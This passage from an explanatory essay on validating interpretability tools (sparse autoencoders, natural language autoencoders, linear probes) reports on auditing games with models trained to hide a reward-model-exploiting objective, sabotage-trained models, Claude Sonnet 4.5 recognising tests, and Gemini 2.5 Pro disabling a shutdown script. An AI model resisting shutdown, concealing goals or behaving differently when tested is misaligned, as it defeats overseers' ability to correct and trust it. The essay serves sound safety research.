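A label could fit every activation and still describe something the model never uses. Researchers therefore change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies, as in the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas prompt. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes such tests more systematic. Researchers state a hypothesis about exactly which parts of a network carry out which steps, then replace activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If the model performs worse, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research applied this method to a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

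With a sparse autoencoder, it matters how researchers make the change. If they edit a feature's strength and put the whole reconstruction back into the model, they also delete everything the autoencoder missed, which can alter behaviour by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

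Here $f_i'$ is the new strength of feature $i$ and $f_i$ the old one.

Even a clean edit that has the predicted effect can support a wrong explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov in which the edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An edit can also make something the model uses look irrelevant, because if the model computes the same thing in two places, removing one may change nothing.

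Researchers can test an explanation from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and grabs it. The NLA's explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation entirely had no effect on Opus 4.6 but reliably produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer at which earlier work had located the planning.

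A vector made from text about mice might simply promote the word "mouse". The experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones is less open to this objection. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the prompt's formula, and the model gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the activation influenced the choice but not that it was a belief. The added vector may act like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, which would affect the model's answer whatever the activation had represented before.

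### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

If a method scores equally well when there is nothing to find, its scores are poor evidence that it has found something. To test for this, researchers have randomised both the model under study and the autoencoder.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Other versions kept the trained embeddings or used the weights from before training. They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens.

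In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped at many layers. The test itself worked, since scores fell close to chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding. In the smallest models, random weights scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as models grew, which is a problem for using these scores at frontier scale.

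Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, with most concepts absent most of the time, and that random layers preserve or even increase this structure. An autoencoder can then find a readable feature that fires on one word, even in a model that has learned nothing about that word. A different measure did separate the trained model from the random versions. Features in the trained model's later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features in the random versions stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

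Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder weights, which determine what makes each feature fire. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The main comparison used the middle of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters:

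| Measure | Fully trained | Headline baseline | Directions or encoder fully fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features (encoder fixed) |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.63 |

(The last column uses slightly different sparsity settings in places.)

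The headline comparison is less damning than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a free component of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and that leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. Autoencoders with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on variance and editing. The concept-detection result is more worrying, since fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the trained autoencoder. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

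Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. An autoencoder with a score like Sonnet's 65% could therefore still miss most of the model's features. Both teams criticize the metrics, but neither concludes that autoencoders find nothing real.

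### Starting an NLA from false statements

NLAs have a comparable control that uses falsehoods in place of random numbers. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA that started from implausible claims reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one. ("Implausible" here means false of the text, since nobody knows the full truth about the activation.) For the warm start, the researchers told Claude to write false statements about each text instead of summaries. Training raised the share of plausible statements only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In the normal NLA, training lowered it from 21% to 7.6%.

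Part of the explanation is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to lie, and reconstruction depends heavily on those words. Many of the falsehoods also fit the text's theme.

The other part follows from the training objective. The reconstructor learns which activations tend to accompany which wording, whatever the wording means. If the verbalizer wrote "dogs" whenever a text was about baking, the reconstructor would learn to turn "dogs" into a baking activation, and the score would be excellent. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the objective can also fail to reward true statements. With activations scaled to length 1, the lowest average error possible for an explanation $z$ is

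$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that receive that explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A true statement that it points east or west rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the error stays at 2, exactly as if the text had said nothing.

Reconstruction accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a text is true, though training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When Claude ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within about the first 100 of 780 training steps, because words that never vary take up space without helping the reconstructor.

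### How much NLAs make up

The false-start experiment used a small, dated model and only a fifth of the usual training texts, so its rates may not apply to Anthropic's own NLAs. But those also confabulate, producing fluent but untrue details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that about 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for finer details. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

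Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a separate model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can evidently be informative as a whole when most of its individual claims are wrong. (Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation. A plan to rhyme with "rabbit" isn't in the text either.)

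The two groups disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose with reconstruction accuracy (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Their alternative objective, which rewards a text for narrowing down the range of possible activations, limited the increase but didn't remove it.

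Tests that change single claims show that the reconstruction score depends little on details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released Qwen NLA. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. That is a lower bound, because the test also missed most topics known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the explanation did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar contrast. The reconstructor matched an explanation to the right activation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. When the comparison was with the same explanation with one claim made false, the original scored better 60.2% of the time, which is hard to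 distinguish from chance with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

Worse, the verbalizer and reconstructor may develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data by showing that a separately trained reconstructor could not use the same wording. The evidence from real models is more reassuring. Translating Opus 4.6 explanations into French or shuffling their points caused only small losses, and a rewrite by an uninvolved model caused little loss in the experiment with 320 comparisons.

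### Agreement between methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes across explanations rather than trusting any single one. They give more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, and use the explanations mainly to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

This has worked in several cases. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated answers, and then found such examples. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. An attribution graph supported this, showing a stronger influence from the earlier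 answer than from the tool's.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when both could make the same mistake, or when one is too coarse to contradict the other. Sparse autoencoder features generally support NLA explanations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the features tend to capture broader concepts, so they can't confirm the details that NLAs most often get wrong. Even two autoencoders may disagree. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant features published for the smallest Sonnet dictionary and found counterparts for only 7 among the features published for the largest. A commenter bet that searching the whole of the largest dictionary would turn up more.

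The hardest case is evaluation awareness, where the claim is that a model privately recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved as it should under three changes:

1. They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.
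2. They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.
3. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within noise.

These results show that the measure tracks something that differs between tests and real use. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the difference could be an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's formatting, and the model need not believe it is being tested. The measure also isn't calibrated. In a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test, partly because the NLA had read only 50 tokens from each long response.

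### Missing ground truth

All of these checks are indirect because nobody has an answer key for a frontier model's activations. Researchers can partly make up for this by planting a fact in a smaller model and testing whether a method finds it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a set of such tests around Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one test, twenty versions of the model each had a secret word to keep, and a judge who saw only the natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) explanation had three guesses at the word. In another, the model read 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model chose the marked wrong option, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. The NLA's explanation should also show whether the mark was the cause.

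Scores on every test improved early in training. After about 100 steps, some kept rising while others stalled or fell, even though reconstruction continued to improve. For example, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the explanations more accurate with little loss elsewhere. Applying the same reward throughout training mostly made them vaguer. A low rate of false claims can therefore mean that the explanations say less, which goes unnoticed unless that is measured too.

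Planted facts are a limited test because a fact that researchers train into a model with narrow examples may stand out more than one the model picked up naturally. Some tests also stop working as models improve. Qwen3-8B guesses a writer's native language better from NLA explanations than from the text, which suggests it has knowledge it can't report. Claude Opus 4.8 works out the answer from the text, so the test reveals no hidden knowledge.

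*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gets ground truth without planting anything, by finding odd behaviour in ordinary use, editing the prompt and sampling new answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An explanation of the error should help someone predict the effect of that edit. But when the researchers gave a predicting model access to NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a related tool that answers questions about activations, it did no better than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The method requires only editing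 prompts and sampling answers, so a developer could use it on a frontier model today.

### What a claim of scale should report

A team that claims its method gives faithful explanations at frontier scale should publish at least the following:

- how well a random sample of labels predicts activations on unseen text, at all strengths and with near misses included
- how many interventions the team tried, how many worked, and how much larger the effects were than those of random changes of the same size
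- the same scores for a randomised model and a randomised version of the tool or, for an NLA, one started from false statements
- for written explanations, the share of claims that are true, given separately for themes and details, along with a measure of vagueness
- which findings a different method confirmed, and what result would have counted against them
- where any ground truth came from, and how the model that supplied it differs from the frontier one.

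Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 covers a good part of this list, including a success rate for steering, a random-vector comparison and false claims broken down by type. The biggest gap is in the controls, because the randomised models, the frozen autoencoders and the false-start NLA all involved models with no more than about 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether a Claude NLA started from false statements would also reconstruct almost as well as a normal one. Anthropic could find out by repeating its training with different summaries.

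## Comparing a method with simpler tools on safety tasks

A faithful explanation adds little to a safety team's work if a simpler tool would have led the team to the same conclusion. Evaluators should therefore check whether an interpretability method beats simpler tools on a defined safety task before they ask whether it changed a decision. The usual alternatives are training a linear probe, writing a better prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and searching its training data.

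These can be hard to beat even on a frontier model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal, and a message warned that it would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model complied every time, and they stopped there without using any tool that looks at activations. (Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change.)

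### Designing the comparison

People should be able to describe the task without mentioning interpretability, so that the comparison is fair to every tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed this rule in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They also wanted an objective score, a goal that other people cared about, and a task on which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a real chance of outperforming other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

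The obvious rival for this task is a linear probe. Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. An SAE probe has the same form but uses only a small set $I$ of features, typically the $k$ whose average strengths differ most between harmful and harmless examples:

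$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in I} v_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c\Big)$$

The SAE probe starts at a disadvantage, because its features contain no information that the activation lacks. The researchers hoped that using so few inputs would keep it from learning accidental patterns in the training data and help it handle new kinds of prompt. They scored both probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

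The test data should include examples from a different source than the training data, since a detector in real use will face attacks that its designers never saw. Researchers also have to choose between methods without using the test scores. Suppose twenty SAE probes are equally good, but chance moves each test score by about 0.01. The highest-scoring probe will then look almost 0.02 better than it is. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, avoided this with their "quiver of arrows" procedure. They used separate validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, recorded its test score, and then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, the second score should be higher.

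Equal effort is the hardest condition to meet because it covers tuning, labels, computing budget and the information each method receives. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one technique that repairs a model's wrong answers by editing SAE features, but it needs the correct answer in advance. Its success rate therefore can't be fairly compared with that of a method that isn't given the answer.

### Detecting harmful intent

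Smith and colleagues trained their probes on one layer of a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests wrapped in four different jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The hardest test had 3,850 examples from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of turning harmful text into a harmless request.

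The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it and were nearly perfect on fresh examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

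One reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost about 0.002 of AUC on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.04–0.05 on new ones. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from flaws in the SAE. Some of it might arise because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts.

The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs for two reasons. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could have matched it but not beaten it by much. Second, SAEs helped improve the probe's training data. While looking through the SAE features, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they corrected this and other differences in format. Otherwise, the probe would presumably have learned to treat questions as harmless. They think they could probably have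 found such flaws in other ways, given more time.

### More than a hundred tasks

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets. One asked whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and another whether one sentence logically followed from another. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the tasks harder in ways that they expected to favour SAEs:

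| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Adding them slightly lowered the score |
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain over a linear probe |
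| Changed prompts | Eight test sets altered, for example by translation | Often worse than a linear probe |

In one failure on changed prompts, a feature used to detect the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was specific to the English phrase and did not fire on the French one at all.

SAE probes came closest to looking useful when the baseline was weak. Probes that read only the last token of a text won on 2.2% of datasets. On 60 of the datasets, the researchers then let the SAE probe use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and its win rate rose to 19.6%. But the baselines still read only the last token. When they could also combine information across tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in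 which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites an exception in which SAEs detected personal information better than simpler tools, although they did worse on English text alone.

The simpler tool for steering is a vector computed as the difference between two average activations. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, such vectors scored 84.5 at making Llama 3.1 8B give relevant answers in a chosen language, compared with 42.3 for vectors made from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap. Most of these comparisons used models far below the frontier, but simple steering also did better in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

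### Auditing games

In all of these tasks, the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditing game removes that advantage by having investigators search for a flaw that someone else has trained into a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the best-known one, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then examined the model using conversation, interpretability tools and training data. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

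One team's failure is weak evidence about what interpretability tools can do alone. The game does show that searching the training data is a strong alternative to them. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, was a good baseline in the game. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". A model that developed a bad objective on its own might not have any such documents in its training data.

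A comparison between tools can also mislead if one side gets more attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because agents fixated on their early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

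If an auditing game includes no benign models, it also can't measure how often an auditor wrongly flags one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three sabotage models and flagged neither benign one. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the sabotage models weren't trained to hide their behaviour, but every auditing comparison should include benign models as controls.

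### Finding a motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the hidden-objective game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as putting chocolate in recipes and never recommending a visit to the doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

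The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Finding the model's odd habits was not enough to win; the agent also had to show that the model had learned that these habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12–15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanation described this as a known bias of reward models.

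SAEs did not reliably help. They found features for single habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them. The researchers trained both tools only on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held implicit knowledge of the Oxford documents. This is a legitimate advantage, since an auditor could also start from a copy of any real model whose weights were available.

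Other choices in the experiment may have favored NLAs. The researchers already knew from earlier work which layer to read, whereas an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to try several. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the older rules undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it mainly benefits agents that can read internals.

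Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so a fair comparison would give the baseline the same amount, which it could use for repeated attempts. If agents without NLAs won 3% of the time, five independent attempts would give them about a 14% chance of at least one win, as $1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$. Somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the five, and the true rate could be well below 3%.

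Whether NLAs improved on data search alone depended on how much of the training data agents could search. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. NLAs didn't help these agents and were almost a distraction. Agents with access to all of the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. NLAs raised these agents' success rate.

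### Tracing misaligned completions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used SAEs to investigate why a model had begun to misbehave on many subjects after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then searched about 2 million features for those that had pushed the model towards the misaligned answers.

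The direct way would be to reset each feature to its average and see how much less likely the answer becomes, but this takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimated the effect instead. Let $L$ be the model's loss on an answer, which is low when the model finds the answer likely. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the activation on a prompt token, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ the average activation over many prompts, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\mathbf{a}$. Then resetting the feature changes the loss by roughly

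$$\Delta L_i \approx -(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the activation is from the average along that direction. A single calculation of $\mathbf{g}$ covers all 2 million features. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the value for the acceptable answer from the value for the misaligned one, then kept the 100 features with the largest differences. Both answers follow the same prompt, so $\mathbf{a}$ is the same for both and only $\mathbf{g}$ differs.

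The researchers tested each of the 100 features by steering the model with it. More of these features changed the model's behaviour than did those in a second set of 100, chosen because their activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first both times. Steering a normal model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It fires most strongly on heated political writing, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

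This work shows a better way to choose among SAE features. It doesn't show that SAEs beat a simpler tool, because the researchers compared SAE features only with other SAE features, including random ones. They could have used the pairs they already had to make an ordinary steering vector, which might have worked as well or better. But that vector would not have come with a readable description, and the link between the two behaviours would have been harder to notice.

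### When nobody knows what to look for

Supporters of SAEs and NLAs can rightly reply that the probing results, which come from detecting known concepts, don't test whether a method can find problems nobody has thought of. SAEs and NLAs can find such problems because they learn without labels. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have thought of the problem.

The critics accept part of this reply. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but recommends building a dataset once there is something definite to study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted finding is also stronger evidence. If a researcher asks a tool whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the tool can use the question to guess the answer. Nobody knew enough to ask that question when Opus 4.6 was answering English prompts in Russian.

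The auditing results support the reply for NLAs much better than for SAEs, which missed the motive in a situation where an unsupervised method should do well. SAEs have a better record at finding flaws in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labelled as correct. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An ordinary linear probe also flagged this kind of sentence. But the researchers checked the probe only after the SAE had led them to the problem, so this doesn't show that they would have found it with the probe alone. A fairer test would give each tool to a separate team that didn't know what was wrong.

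Marks defends interpretability on different grounds, and attributes only about 35% of its expected value to unanticipated problems. Marks attributes more of the value to overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model might answer with what it believes, or with what it thinks its human supervisor believes. If the two match on every example that people can label, a probe can't be trained to tell them apart, but a tool that shows how the model reached its answer might still reveal which one it gave.

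Marks and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this. They removed a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting SAE features, without using any labels for gender. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than expected but says the argument still holds for harder tasks. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice, since developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

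Another possibility is that SAEs find the model's own concepts, which don't quite match the human ones in a labelled dataset. One reader of Smith and colleagues therefore suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what a model will do, such as whether it will refuse. The prompt-editing experiment by Karvonen and colleagues was such a test, and neither SAEs nor NLAs helped. The case for unsupervised methods currently rests on a small number of discoveries, and few researchers have counted the false leads that came with them.

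### Who gets the credit when a linear probe wins

Whether a linear probe outperforming other methods counts as progress in interpretability depends on how interpretability is defined. Under the narrow definition, only reverse engineering counts, so a method must recover something of how the model reaches its output. Under the broad definition, any use of the model's internals counts, including a probe that nobody can explain. The DeepMind team now also includes work that tries to understand a model without looking inside it, such as reading its written reasoning.

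| Result | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe detects harmful intent | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Agents with NLAs find a hidden motive | Mostly doesn't count, since NLAs describe contents and not the steps of a computation | Counts |
| SAE attribution finds the "provocative" feature | Partly counts, since it identifies a cause | Counts |
| Agents find the motive by searching the training data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
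| Written reasoning explains Gemini's resistance to shutdown | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The probing results count as a defeat for interpretability only under the narrow definition, since the broad one treats probes as interpretability tools too. Under the broad definition, interpretability easily passes the running reading, because a linear probe needs only activations and labels, and it has a good chance of passing the decision reading. A single probe adds almost nothing to coverage, so the choice of definition makes no difference there.

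Marks classifies a probe by how people use it. If they use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found, it is a baseline from outside interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues went further with a probe they had trained to tell AI-written text from human writing. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded mostly to punctuation. The AI-written examples had tended to end with a full stop. Marks regards this sort of use as arguably interpretability, so its success weakens the case for SAEs but not for the field as a whole, whereas the case for the whole field is weaker when semantic search solves an auditing game.

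The broad definition also calls for a different baseline. If a linear probe counts as interpretability, it has to outperform tools that don't use the model's internals, such as a text classifier run on the same prompt. Smith and colleagues compared two ways of reading activations, so their score of 0.999 doesn't show that detecting harmful intent requires activations. Even if a text classifier were just as accurate, a probe might require less extra compute because it reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway.

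## Establishing that a finding changed a safety decision

An interpretability method can beat every simpler tool on a safety task and still make no difference, because the company might have trained and released the same model without it. Showing that a finding changed a decision requires knowing what the company decided, when, and why, which companies seldom publish. In their system cards, risk reports and accounts of incidents, internal evidence (evidence from a model's activations rather than its words and actions) often appears a few pages away from a decision, with no explanation of whether it affected that decision.

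### Five things "changed a decision" could mean

| Grade | What happened | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A safety report includes an internal finding | The report itself |
| Corroboration | The finding supported, qualified or explained a behavioural result | An account of both results, including what the team had concluded from behaviour alone |
| Training change | Staff altered data, rewards or training environments, or went back to an earlier version of the model | A dated change record that cites the finding, and a test before and after |
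| Production monitor | A tool that reads activations runs on real use and can trigger a response | A deployment document that names the signal and the response |
| Release decision | The company delayed, restricted or stopped a release | A decision memo with reasons, and the plan it replaced |

A mention or a corroboration doesn't satisfy the decision reading, because neither changes what the company does. The order roughly follows how much the company gives up, but repairing a serious fault in the training data can matter more than adding a monitor that rarely fires.

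### The counterfactual test

The test is whether the company would have made the same decision if nobody had looked inside the model. A simple model shows when the answer is no. Let $O$ be the odds of a serious problem given the behavioural evidence alone, and $T$ the odds at which the company would hold a model back. A worrying internal finding multiplies the odds by $L$, which measures how much more likely the finding is if the problem is real than if it isn't. The finding changes the decision only if

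$$O < T \le L\,O$$

Suppose the company holds a model back if the chance of a serious problem is at least 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A weak finding with $L = 2$ then changes the decision only if behavioural tests had already put the chance between about 5% and 10%. Below that range, the finding doesn't raise the chance to 10%, and above it, the company would hold the model back on the behavioural tests alone. A strong finding with $L = 50$ would change the decision if the tests had put the chance anywhere between about 0.2% and 10%.

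No company publishes these numbers, so outsiders have to rely on cruder signs. The most useful is the order of events, since a result that arrived after the decision can't have caused it. It also helps to know whether the company abandoned an earlier plan, and whether other evidence would have been enough on its own to justify the decision.

Reassuring results are harder to judge. A test that finds nothing wrong may still have been part of the decision, if a bad result would have stopped the release. But unless the company wrote down beforehand which result would have stopped it, outsiders can't tell whether the test mattered or was only for show. Interpretability evidence can also change when a decision is made without changing what is decided, for example by exposing in a day a fault that staff would otherwise have found in a month.

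### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's 2025 misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed almost perfect, and Nanda describes the result as 0% misaligned. But Sonnet had recognised when it was being tested, and was much better at this than earlier models.

Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting the vector while the model ran seemed to stop it from treating the situation as a test, so they could rerun the evaluations. Anthropic's system card has separate sections on how this affected honeypot scenarios, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and longer, multi-turn audits.

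This corroboration is unusually valuable because without it nobody could tell what the original score meant. A team without access to activations would have had to write more realistic tests or trust its results less. Anthropic released the model. The finding would count as influencing the release decision only if a bad result under steering would have stopped the release, and proving that would require a rule written in advance.

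### The Russian replies of Claude Opus 4.6

The best published candidate for an interpretability finding that changed training concerns Opus 4.6's early tendency to answer English prompts in Russian. NLAs helped Anthropic trace this to half-translated training examples.

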